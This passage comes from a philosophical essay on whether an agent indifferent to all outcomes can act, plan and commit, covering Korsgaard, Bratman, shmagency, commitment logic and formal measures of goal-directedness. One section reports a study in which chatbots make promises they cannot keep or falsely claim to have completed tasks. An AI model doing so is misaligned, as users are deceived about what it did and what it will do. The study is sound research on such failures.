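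Plato's defective souls also lie between justice and collapse. Someone who lives for honour may be unable to surrender even when surrender is best for the city he is defending. A prudent miser holds down his expensive desires only because indulging them is unprofitable, and he may lose control when the temptation is strong enough. Each has a principle that unifies him while circumstances are favourable. The tyrannical soul is furthest from justice, and one obsession rules it completely.

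This reply requires agency to come in degrees, and Garnett thinks Korsgaard's argument doesn't allow that. A person either identifies with a principle or doesn't. Jeremy identifies with his and follows it faithfully. To rank him below a just person, Korsgaard has to shift from whether he has a constitution to whether he has a good one, which for her means one that unifies the soul. Garnett asks why unity in this richer sense should be a standard of agency. The architect Frank Gehry deliberately built himself a disjointed house in Santa Monica, and this doesn't make it defective as a house.

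Jeremy's bad evening doesn't prove much about his soul either. Suppose the book was a rare edition he wanted to give his father, and he was hoping to win Neil's affection. Then each change of course might have been sensible, and a thoroughly just person could have ended up at home with the same headache.

Pauer-Studer (2017) makes a similar point in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, observing that people often plan evil carefully and may be fully unified while they carry it out. She also finds it inconsistent for Korsgaard to justify the categorical imperative by saying that an autonomous will must follow it, yet explain bad action by saying that an autonomous will can adopt some other law. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* argues that constitutive norms, which both describe agents and guide them, fit badly with Korsgaard's idea of an agent as the author of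 her actions.

Pauer-Studer's solution is to make the categorical imperative constitutive of morality rather than of agency. If a chess player moves a pawn crosswise once by mistake, her opponent will correct her, but if she keeps doing it, she has stopped playing chess. Similarly, someone who rejected morality outright would risk her standing as a *moral* agent. On this view, a totally indifferent pilot, who doesn't care whether she drowns her passengers or lands them, has left the practice of morality but could still be an agent.

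If Korsgaard is right about degrees, the pilot with the leftward rule probably belongs near the bottom of the scale, close to the soul that chooses by lot. For Korsgaard, unity is an arrangement of parts for getting something done, and the pilot has nothing to get done. If unity were simply freedom from inner conflict, she would be at the top. Korsgaard discusses Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will one day inherit large estates. Expecting to grow conservative with age, he signs a contract to give them to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to release him from it, even if he asks her to. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself. The pilot never could be, since she would not object to anything a later self might do, but we would hardly call her the most unified agent of all.

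### Acting so as to make sense

David Velleman's constitutivism seems to leave more room for an indifferent agent. In *How We Get Along* (2009), as Paakkunainen (2018) explains it, he holds that agency has the constitutive aim of self-understanding. Every action comes partly from a drive to make sense to oneself. This drive affects which of our other desires we pursue and how we fit them together. The better an action lets the person understand what she is doing, the better it is *as* an action, even if it is not a moral one.

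In an earlier book, Velleman describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot think why he is there. He could keep walking, but he stops because he is reluctant to carry on doing something he doesn't understand.

Velleman also thinks an intention is a kind of expectation that makes itself true, which might help the pilot. Before she picks a harbour, nothing makes going to harbour five more intelligible than going to harbour three. Once she has decided on five, she expects to go there and would be baffled to find herself steering for three. The drive to make sense would then keep her on course, though she still wouldn't mind where she landed.

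If this aim is an ordinary desire, she probably can't have it and still be totally indifferent, because she would prefer futures in which she understood herself to futures in which she didn't. There are two ways to resist this conclusion. The aim might work more like our sense of balance, which corrects our posture without our ranking anything. Or making sense might be a feature of how she acts, not a result she hopes to produce. Since outcomes exclude the acts that lead to them, an aim that concerns only the act would not, strictly speaking, affect how she ranks outcomes. Much then depends on whether such an aim can move her without itself being a preference.

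But suppose the pilot does aim to understand herself. We usually explain what people do by what they want. For example, a man goes to the kitchen because he is thirsty. If the pilot fought a gale all night to reach harbour five, knowing that she did not care about reaching it, she would find her own behaviour very hard to explain. She could easily explain drifting, since she doesn't mind where the tide takes her. Her aim might therefore lead her to do as little as possible, unless she had some other explanation for steering, such as that she has always steered and does so now out of habit.

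### The shmagent

Korsgaard and Velleman want to derive reasons from the nature of agency. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) defends his 2006 objection to this strategy. He is willing to grant that agency has constitutive standards, but he denies that this gives anyone a reason to meet them.

Chess has constitutive standards too. They determine which moves are legal and which are good, but they don't give me a reason to play chess or to play it well. Paakkunainen illustrates this with an invented game of stealing food from children, which has rules for doing it well. Even if I have started playing and can't stop, I still seem to have no reason to steal the food.

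Enoch illustrates the objection with a *shmagent*, a being that lacks whatever the constitutivist says is constitutive of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. It performs "shmactions" instead of actions, and is happy with them. If we tell it that it is failing as an agent, it can ask why it should be one. Any answer seems to appeal to a reason that does not come from agency, in which case constitutivism does not explain all reasons.

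Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is not like a game. The rules of a game bind only those with a good enough reason to play, and a chess player can stop playing and consider, as a parent or an employee, whether to start again. But agency covers everything we undertake, including chess, parenthood and employment. It is also closed, meaning that nobody can step outside it to weigh up whether to be an agent, because weighing that up is already an exercise of agency.

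Enoch answers that being unable to leave does not create a reason. If it did, the compulsive player would have a reason to steal the children's food. Ferrero disagrees, and in 2018 he argued that the revised objection fails too.

Some constitutivists have looked for a reply that does not depend on inescapability. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks that philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection because they have mistaken the source of the authority of agency's norm. Paakkunainen argues that a constitutivist doesn't need a reason to be an agent, because such a reason would contribute nothing to the explanation of how reasons come from agency. If it came from somewhere other than the nature of agency, it wouldn't help show that reasons come from agency. If it came from the nature of agency, the constitutivist would already have explained how agency can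 give rise to one reason, and could explain the others in the same way. She admits that the main task remains, which is to show how the nature of agency gives rise to any reasons.

The objection has defenders besides Enoch. The usual reply is that an agent who tried to become a shmagent would defeat herself. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepts this but points out that it doesn't cover shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to enter. Another reply is that we ought to be agents because agency is valuable. Leffler answers that this leaves open how much we ought to care about that value, and therefore which norms follow from it. Enoch has since challenged Smith's version of constitutivism in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*.

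Another criticism, which Walden (2018) explains in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, is that constitutivists equivocate between two senses of agency. Agency in a very general sense may be inescapable, but little follows from it. Korsgaard derives her imperatives, and Velleman his aim of self-understanding, from a more demanding kind of agency, which may be optional. Elijah Millgram suspects that actions have no more in common than games do. He compares theories of action to styles of computer programming, which people invented to solve problems and which don't capture the essence of a program. Walden himself thinks agency resembles art, in that what counts as an instance of it is permanently open to dispute. The pilot might then be a borderline case of an agent, as a blank canvas is a borderline case of art.

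### Not caring whether one is an agent

Neither the totally indifferent pilot nor a shmagent cares about being an agent, but a shmagent may care about many other things, while the pilot cares about nothing. A shmagent also lacks agency by definition, whereas the pilot may be an agent who doesn't care that she is one.

Enoch's objection is about whether the pilot has a *reason* to meet the standards of agency, not whether she meets them. A constitutivist could therefore lose the argument about reasons and still be right about what an agent is. Even a successful constitutivist argument would not make the pilot care, because she could agree that she has excellent reasons to be a better agent and still not change.

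The comparison with mammals is too simple for Korsgaard's view. In a later paper, *Constitutivism and the Virtues*, Korsgaard says that the principles of agency are standards by which an agent *makes herself* an agent, whereas nobody becomes a mammal by conforming to a standard. A house doesn't care whether it has a roof, but someone else builds it, while an agent on this view has to build herself. If the pilot doesn't care whether the work of making herself an agent gets done, it may not get done. She might do it from habit, or because of the leftward rule, but she wouldn't notice anything wrong if she stopped.

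Ferrero's argument also stops working here. While the pilot is asking whether to be an agent, she is using her agency. But she doesn't have to ask. She can take her hands off the helm and stop deciding things without having decided to stop, and by her own ranking nothing has gone wrong. She is then like Leffler's outsider, except that she is not considering whether to come in. Hunger would bring most people back to the helm within a day or so, but if she came back, it would be for no reason.

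## Can a plan bind an agent that does not care which outcome it gets?

Korsgaard's instrumental principle restricts the pilot only if something other than desire keeps her to one destination. Michael Bratman thinks a plan can do this. If he is right, the pilot is committed to harbour 3 once she has picked it, even though she still doesn't prefer it.

### What a plan changes

Bratman starts by distinguishing intending something from wanting it. If the pilot knows she can't both sail and sleep tonight, she can still rationally want to do both, but she can't rationally intend to do both.

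Suppose she picks harbour 3 at breakfast. She then treats her destination as settled and reconsiders it only if something unexpected comes up, such as a gale warning. Her plan is still incomplete, so she has to work out how much fuel to buy, when the tide will be high enough to cross the sandbank, and who will unload. She also has to turn down whatever conflicts with the plan. If someone offers to pay her to take a parcel to harbour 7 by noon, she says no without weighing the money, because she can't be in both places. Bratman calls this a filter on which options are admissible. A large enough fee might make her reconsider, but most offers don't.

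Bratman regards these demands as part of having a plan. According to the review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. Other people can then rely on the plan. The pilot radios ahead, the harbourmaster at harbour 3 keeps a berth free, and the buyer sends a lorry.

None of this requires her to prefer harbour 3. She picked it as a shopper picks one of several identical tins, and her plan now guides her course, her fuel and her promises just as it would if she had preferred it.

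### Why not switch every hour?

Harbour 3 was no better than harbour 5 at breakfast and is still no better at ten o'clock, so it isn't obvious what is wrong with heading for harbour 5 at ten and harbour 1 at eleven.

For a pilot with a cargo to land, the answer is fairly simple. Suppose the eight harbours lie three hours away in eight directions, and each change of course costs her whatever progress she has made. If she picks afresh at random every hour, she arrives only when she happens to pick the same harbour three times running. With *n* harbours and *r* hours of sailing, the average wait is

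(*n*^*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1) = (8³ − 1) / (8 − 1) = 73 hours,

compared with three hours if she sticks to her first pick. She has a good reason to keep to *some* plan, although she had no reason to form this one rather than another.

The pilot also gains reasons to keep to her plan as she carries it out. Once she has bought the chart for harbour 3 and paid for the berth, she has more reason to go there than she did before. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. Reconsidering also takes time, so a pilot who did it constantly would have less attention left for avoiding rocks.

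A worse problem arises when neither option is better but switching from one to the other is worse than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to weigh against each other. Abraham might therefore set out for the mountain and then turn back at its foot, since each choice is permissible when he makes it. But he would then have disobeyed God and lost Isaac's trust, which is worse than refusing at the start.

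All these reasons depend on the agent minding something. A totally indifferent pilot doesn't mind whether she arrives after three hours, after 73, or never. Nor does she mind wasting fuel or losing the berth fee. Bratman's early defence of planning was largely pragmatic. It appealed to the benefits that planning brings to creatures with limited time and many things to coordinate, but those benefits are worth nothing to this pilot.

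She could still have a plan. After picking harbour 3, she might keep steering there out of habit, buy fuel when the tank ran low and ignore the man with the parcel. Her plan would then restrict her deliberation just as Bratman describes, but she would have no reason to let it.

### Acting together with oneself

Stone explains in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* that Bratman later came to think the pragmatic defence was not enough, and added one based on self-governance. The new defence is more promising for the pilot, since it might explain what is wrong with switching even when switching leaves the pilot no worse off.

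The account relies on Bratman's self-governing policies, such as a man's settled policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. As with Frankfurt's second-order volitions, we need to know why the policy should represent where he stands any more than the wish does. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) starts from the idea that adults reflect on their motives, make plans, and see themselves as agents who persist through time. The policy represents where the man stands because it connects what he does on Monday to what he does on Friday. John Locke's followers think that roughly this kind of psychological connection makes someone the same person over time.

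Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, and who can't say that either is better. He decides to stay. Later he thinks it over again and decides to fight, though nothing has changed. Bratman calls this "shuffling". The young man governs himself at each moment, since he acts on something he values, but his shuffling makes him less self-governing over time.

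Bratman's first argument for this is that the function of plans is to settle things, so self-governance over time consists partly in letting plans settle them. He admits that the argument is inconclusive. A critic could reply that plans have this function only while the agent still thinks the reasons, on balance, strongly favour them, and the young man never thought that.

Bratman's second argument compares one person at two times with two people acting together. If you and I are painting a house together, each of us intends that we paint it partly through the other's intention. We also fit our plans to each other's, and we both know all this. He finds something similar in a single person who carries out a plan. At breakfast the pilot intends to dock at harbour 3 through the intention she will have that afternoon. In the afternoon she intends to dock there to follow through on the morning's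 decision, using the tide table she worked out then. The morning pilot and the afternoon pilot are like two people sailing the boat together. If she shuffles, the afternoon pilot drops what the morning pilot was doing.

Bratman notes that the comparison is only partial, since the afternoon pilot can't influence the morning one. But he gives a closer case, the building of a cathedral over several generations, where later builders can't influence earlier ones either.

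Shuffling does less harm when the agent keeps a broader plan. A student who moves from criminal law to tort law may still be carrying out her plan to get a law degree, and the pilot who turns from harbour 3 to harbour 5 may still be carrying out her plan to land the cargo. Even so, Bratman thinks the pilot has lost some self-governance if she could easily have stuck to harbour 3.

Bratman proposes that planning agents normally care about governing themselves over time for its own sake. He thinks this explains willpower. For example, someone resolves in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party, but by evening a second glass seems like a good idea. If she cares enough about governing herself over time, this can lead her to keep her resolution.

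The totally indifferent pilot can't have self-governance as an end, because she would then prefer the futures in which she governed herself. So Bratman's account shows what she loses by shuffling, but gives her no reason to avoid the loss. A pilot who is indifferent only about harbours can still care about being someone who follows through, and this gives her a reason to stay on course even if switching takes no extra time or effort.

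The totally indifferent pilot also has no regrets, and Bratman needs regret to stop his account from demanding too much. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, you will receive a large reward if you decide now to drink a disgusting toxin later. You get the reward before the time comes to drink, and you keep it even if you don't drink. Bratman doesn't think self-governance requires you to drink. He distinguishes this case from the party by asking how you would feel afterwards. You would regret drinking the toxin, but you wouldn't regret refusing the second glass. The pilot would regret neither, so she can't use this test to decide which of her plans to keep.

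The philosopher C. I. Lewis, whom Lenman quotes in *The Politics of the Self*, drew the stronger conclusion that consistency of any kind would be pointless if we could never later regret what we do now.

Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) also gives looking back an important role, but disputes Bratman's version of the regret condition. In his view, a person who commits herself aims at unity with a later self who will look back on both the decision and the act. He rejects Korsgaard's view that she must identify with a general principle. The pilot, tied up at harbour 5 that evening, could look back and notice that she had meant to go to harbour 3, and she could even find it odd, but she wouldn't feel that she had let herself down.

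She might instead make switching impossible by lashing the helm, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Bratman counts Ulysses's tactic as self-management rather than self-governance, because Ulysses is not in charge while the sirens sing. Ferrero (2010) similarly says in *Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* that a past decision guides a person without physically forcing her. But a totally indifferent pilot has no reason to lash the helm.

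### Can a decision create a reason?

Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons?* that a decision can't itself be a reason to act. If it could, a plan might bind even an agent who doesn't care about anything. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If your intention is a reason, nothing outweighs it, so now you *ought* to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect. He calls this the bootstrapping objection and credits it to Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

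The pilot's pick is very close to Broome's case. The objection is more striking when the plan is wicked. If decisions created reasons, deciding to drown a witness would give a smuggler a reason to buy a heavy chain.

So Bratman can't say that the pilot's plan simply adds a reason to go to harbour 3. His original view was that a plan provides a framework for weighing her other reasons, by raising questions about means and excluding incompatible options. In later work he allowed that an intention can sometimes give a person a reason to take the means, provided that she has reason to govern herself and taking the means is part of doing so. Such a reason doesn't come from nothing. For the same reason, it is of no use to someone who has no reason to govern herself. (If everyone has such a reason whatever they care about, the totally indifferent pilot has one too, but she won't be moved by it.)

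Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to derive the reason for taking the means from the reasons for the end, rather than from the intention. *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* (White 2020) objects that such accounts go wrong when several ends are permissible. The pilot had as much reason to go to harbour 5 as to harbour 3. If her decision made no difference, she would have as much reason to buy the chart for harbour 5 as the one for harbour 3, even while sailing for harbour 3.

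Philosophers disagree about whether intending an end gives a reason to take the means. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, sorts them into three groups. Some, such as Mark Schroeder and Korsgaard, think it does. Others, such as T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang, think it does so only when the other reasons don't settle the matter. A third group, which includes Bratman and Broome, rejects both views. Brunero offers a new version of the bootstrapping objection against the first two groups, whereas Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails.

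### Committing oneself without approving

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains how a plan can put pressure on someone who sees nothing good in it. He rejects Korsgaard's claim that to choose something is to accept a principle about what one has reason to do. His main evidence is weakness of will. On the first warm day of the summer term, a lecturer may skip his class and go to the beach. The thought that it would be pleasant tempts him, and he commits himself to going without endorsing the choice. He needn't believe that the pleasure gives him any reason to skip the class.

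For Wallace, then, committing oneself is an act of will that goes beyond any desire or judgement. Yet the lecturer can still be rational or irrational in how he goes about his bad plan, for example in whether he remembers to take the car keys. Wallace explains this by the need for a person's *beliefs* to cohere. Applied to the pilot, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To intend to dock at harbour 3, she must believe that she can.
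2. She believes that she can only if she intends to buy fuel, since the tank is nearly empty and fuel won't appear by accident.
3. She knows that she doesn't intend to buy fuel.
4. So her beliefs imply both that she can dock at harbour 3 and that she can't.

This seems to be the best account of how a plan could bind a totally indifferent agent, because contradictory beliefs are a defect whether or not she cares about harbour 3. It assumes that she has beliefs, which some philosophers would deny. She can also easily remove the contradiction without buying the fuel, by dropping the plan. Wallace's argument connects her means to her end while she has that end, but gives her no reason to keep it.

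Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, thinks an act of will can do more. Suppose Harry needs a kidney. If he is the barista you chat to every morning, you have no special reason to give him one of yours. If he is your partner and you are committed to him, you may well have one. Chang attributes the difference to an *internal* commitment: you will that Harry's interests be a reason for you, and under the right conditions, willing this makes it so. Unlike a promise, she argues, such a commitment does not require the other person to be aware of it.

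Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because she thinks some reasons come from the will and others exist already. She doesn't think we can will just anything into being a reason. Typically, a person could rationally either make an internal commitment or not. This fits Chang's view that options can be on a par, since someone whose other reasons don't settle a choice can give herself a further reason by committing herself.

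On Chang's view, the pilot could choose a feature of harbour 3, such as its quiet water, and will it to count in favour of going there. She would then have a reason not to switch, which she had created herself. Broome finds it incredible that a person can create a reason by an act of will. Chang's view is easier to believe about a partner like Harry than about quiet water, perhaps because people who commit themselves to a partner usually love him already and go on to organise their lives around him.

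Chang denies that a commitment is fundamentally a desire, an emotion or a disposition. On her view, a totally indifferent pilot might therefore be able to commit herself to Harry at any time, though nothing she cares about would prompt her to do it. But someone who does not care whether Harry lives or dies has hardly committed herself to him. If the pilot really made his interests count in what she did, we would expect her to start preferring futures in which he recovered, and that would end her total indifference.

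### A definition of commitment in symbols

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because they wanted to build machines that would neither drop a task at every distraction nor pursue it forever. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out a logic that specifies when an agent may drop a goal. Its central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if

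P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[ BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ].

BEL means "believes", ¬ means "not", and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now but will be true at some point. Let *p* be "the boat is docked at harbour 3". Then the pilot has a persistent goal that *p* if:

- her goal is that the boat will later be docked at harbour 3;
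- she believes it isn't docked there yet; and
- before she gives up the goal, she will come to believe either that the boat has docked there or that it never will.

In this logic, an intention to do something is roughly a persistent goal of having done it knowingly. A pilot who shuffles has no persistent goal of reaching harbour 3, because she drops the goal while she still believes she can get there.

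Cohen and Levesque's definition takes choice as basic and doesn't mention preference. An agent has chosen a set of the futures she believes possible, and her goals are whatever holds in every future in that set. If the pilot picks harbour 3, she narrows the set to futures in which she docks there. She needn't rank those futures above the others.

This gives one exact meaning to accepting every possible future. If the pilot doesn't narrow the set at all, her goals are whatever holds in every future she thinks possible, and so whatever she believes is bound to happen. She could have a persistent goal that the tide turn at four, but not one that she dock at harbour 3, unless she thought that was inevitable. Total indifference is different from refusing to narrow the set, because an agent who ranks all futures equally may still choose among them. If she does, she can be as committed as any other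 agent.

Under this definition, the pilot would keep heading for harbour 3 even after the buyer had cancelled the order, because docking there was still possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a goal that is persistent relative to some condition *q*. The agent may drop such a goal if she comes to believe that *q* is false. An ordinary pilot would choose "the buyer still wants the cargo" as her condition. A totally indifferent pilot would be equally satisfied with that condition, "the lighthouse is white", or no condition.

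### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used simulations to study how firmly an agent should stick to its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. Their agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and some holes were worth more than others. It planned a route to one hole at a time, and the grid kept changing while it planned.

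Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the grid changed, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before planning again. A "bold" agent completed its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the points available.

Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still fine. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, since they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Bold agents improved if they also replanned whenever their target vanished, which is close to what Cohen and Levesque's definition allows. Later experiments on a fuller version of Tileworld confirmed that the value of sticking to a plan depends heavily on the environment.

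These results support Bratman's pragmatic argument, but also show how much it depends on the agent having something to gain. If every hole were worth nothing, bold and cautious agents would all score zero out of a possible zero, and their effectiveness would be undefined. We therefore can't use the simulation to determine how committed a totally indifferent agent ought to be, because no degree of commitment would serve it better than another.

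A recent experiment gives a further reason for resolve. In *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), simulated agents chose a target by planning ahead and then pursued it without replanning. When the rewards for cooperating were low, agents that committed early did better than agents that spread the same amount of planning over the whole episode. Agents that constantly re-evaluated overreacted to random noise and often abandoned joint goals too soon. The pilot's problem is more extreme, because if she values two harbours exactly equally, any noise at all could make her switch from one to the other.

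### Testing commitment in language models

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examines how readily people and language models change goals. Participants worked toward a goal and could switch to alternatives. One measure was the indifference point, which is how much better an alternative had to be before the participant was as likely to switch as to stay. A positive score means the participant tended to keep a goal even when an alternative was slightly better.

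| Participant | Indifference point (mean) | Goals completed (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 |

Centaur, a model trained to imitate human choices in psychology experiments, switched even when the alternative was slightly worse, and completed about half as many goals as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched only once each in ten of its 40 runs and never in the other 30, too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

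The indifference point is useful because it separates commitment from preference. If someone stays with a goal that she ranks slightly below an alternative, her ranking can't explain why she stays. But the test needs alternatives that the participant herself considers better, so it couldn't score the totally indifferent pilot, however faithfully she steered for harbour 3.

We could measure her persistence without knowing what she wants. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses an "intention quotient", which compares an agent's chance of bringing something about with the best and worst chances that any policy would give it:

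(*P*_actual − *P*_min) / (*P*_max − *P*_min).

Suppose the best steering would get the pilot to harbour 3 with probability 0.95, the worst with probability 0.05, and hers with probability 0.86. Her quotient is (0.86 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.9. If it stays high until she arrives or learns that she can't, she has behaved like a committed agent, whereas a shuffler's quotient would rise and fall all day. However, her quotient would also be high for anything that reliably accompanies going to harbour 3, such as passing the lighthouse, which she may not intend.

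Telling an agent to commit doesn't necessarily make it more successful. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared adding a commitment instruction to a language-model agent's task with adding filler text of the same length. The instruction made the agent's behaviour less variable than the filler did, but the reduction was not statistically reliable when compared with adding nothing. There was no evidence that the instruction made the answers more accurate. The agent's internal states also became more alike with the filler alone, so this similarity is poor evidence of commitment.

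People often care less about whether an agent sticks to its own plans than about whether it does what it told them it would do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises a chatbot cannot keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a system that won't run again until the user writes. The study used 293 requests. With no tools and no information about how they were deployed, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by making such promises or by falsely claiming to have already done the task. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%. Even when the models had a tool that could set the reminder, they all sometimes promised one without using the tool.

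The pilot's promise to the harbourmaster isn't empty in this sense, because she has a sound boat and knows the way. If she is totally indifferent, though, she won't keep it for his sake or to protect her reputation. He can still rely on her if she has a steady habit of finishing what she starts, and the best evidence of that is how often she has arrived where she said she would.

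## Do formal measures of agency give an indifferent system a score of zero?

The harbourmaster can use the pilot's record of arriving where she said she would to judge how far to rely on her, but not whether she is an agent, since a tram, which isn't an agent, has a better record. Several researchers have tried to define agency, or something close to it, by a thing's effect on the future. On this view, an agent steers the world into a small part of the possible futures, and we should be able to measure how much it steers. A being that accepts every future scores zero on some of these measures but can get the maximum score on others, because those are calculated only from its behaviour, not from how it ranks the outcomes.

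### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs only a set of possible outcomes and the agent's preference ordering over them. We count the outcomes that she ranks at least as high as the one she reached, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take minus the base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes).

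The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that she hit a target half the size. For the pilot's eight harbours:

| How she ranks the harbours | Where she docks | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 first, the rest tied | 3 | −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits |
| 3 first, the rest tied | 5 | −log₂(8/8) = 0 bits |
| 1 to 4 tied for first, the rest tied below | 3 | −log₂(4/8) = 1 bit |
| all eight tied | anywhere | −log₂(8/8) = 0 bits |

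A totally indifferent pilot therefore scores zero however well she steers. Even if she brought the boat through a gale to the exact berth she had picked, every other outcome would have been at least as good to her.

The formula gives an absurd result for a pilot with a total preferential gap. She ranks no other harbour at least as high as the one she reached, so only that harbour counts, and she scores 3 bits wherever she lands. This happens because the measure assumes a complete ordering. If we counted the outcomes that are *not worse* than the one she reached, she would score zero, like the indifferent pilot.

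Counting also treats all harbours as equally easy to reach. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good if the agent does nothing. If the tide would carry an unsteered boat to harbour 3 half the time, a pilot who wants to go there scores only 1 bit by arriving. For the indifferent pilot this probability is 1 whatever the tide does, so she still scores zero.

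One commenter on that essay objects that the measure ignores how hard an outcome was to bring about. Suppose one button produces the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are vastly different. The indifferent pilot presents the opposite problem, since she can make a great effort that adds nothing to her score.

An observer usually doesn't know how an agent ranks outcomes. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, a mind may have wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose there is an optimiser only if this improves our predictions by more than it complicates them. We don't need to say that a coin *wants* to land heads if "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. By this standard we have no reason to describe the totally indifferent pilot as optimising, because her ranking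 doesn't help us predict where she will go.

Yudkowsky also points out that optimising anything requires some indifference. The second law of thermodynamics implies that putting one thing in order creates disorder somewhere else. The pilot can steer to harbour 3 because she doesn't mind what happens to the heat from her engine. If she cared as much about every molecule of the exhaust as about the harbour, she could never improve matters by her own standard. Being indifferent to *most* things is therefore normal for an agent.

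### Systems that settle into a small set of states

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it will roll to the bottom even if we push it. So does a building site with its workers, because if we knock down some walls overnight, the workers will replace them. A satellite doesn't qualify because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

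The ordinary pilot, her boat and the sea around them form an optimising system. When a gust pushes her off course, she corrects for it. The system still counts as optimising even though any of the eight harbours will do, because they are a tiny part of all the places the boat could be.

If every state is a target, the target set is as large as the basin. Any system would then count as reaching its target, since it starts there and no disturbance could remove it. Flint avoids this by requiring the target set to be small relative to the basin, but doesn't specify how small. So if the pilot came to accept more and more outcomes, there would be no sharp point at which she stopped qualifying.

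However, a target in Flint's sense is just where the system tends to end up, whether or not anyone wants it to. If the totally indifferent pilot has a firm habit of steering for harbour 3 and correcting for the wind, she and her boat are as much an optimising system as they would be if she cared about getting there. If she takes her hands off the helm, the boat may behave more like the satellite. But if all the currents lead to one beach, the boat and the sea are an optimising system without her help.

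Flint separately considers how easily a small change could give a system a new target. A passenger's remark might send the pilot to harbour 5, but a change that small would not send the ball to another valley. This difference distinguishes the pilot from the ball without depending on what she wants.

### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. We choose a candidate utility function, work out how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, and find the level that best predicts what the actual system does. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

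For a single decision among *n* options, with *u*(*d*) as the expected utility of option *d*, the predicted probability of choosing *d* is

π_β(*d*) = exp(β · *u*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β · *u*(*d*′)),

where the sum covers all the options *d*′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the prediction is a random choice, and as β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. MacDermott and colleagues use predictions of this form because they are the most random ones that yield a given expected utility, and so assume as little else as possible. The score of a policy π is then

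MEG(π, *u*) = max over β of E[log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)],

where E is the average over what the thing does under π. If it makes several decisions, we add up the bracket for each.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms (about 0.28 bits), and one that always does so scores 0.69 (1 bit). If the pilot wants to reach harbour 3 and always sails there, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1, so she scores log₂ 1 − log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If she sails there on four voyages out of five and spreads the rest evenly over the other harbours, she scores about 1.7 bits.

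Now let *u* be constant, so that *u*(*d*) = *c* for every harbour. Whatever β is, the predicted probability of each harbour is

exp(β*c*) / (8 · exp(β*c*)) = 1/8.

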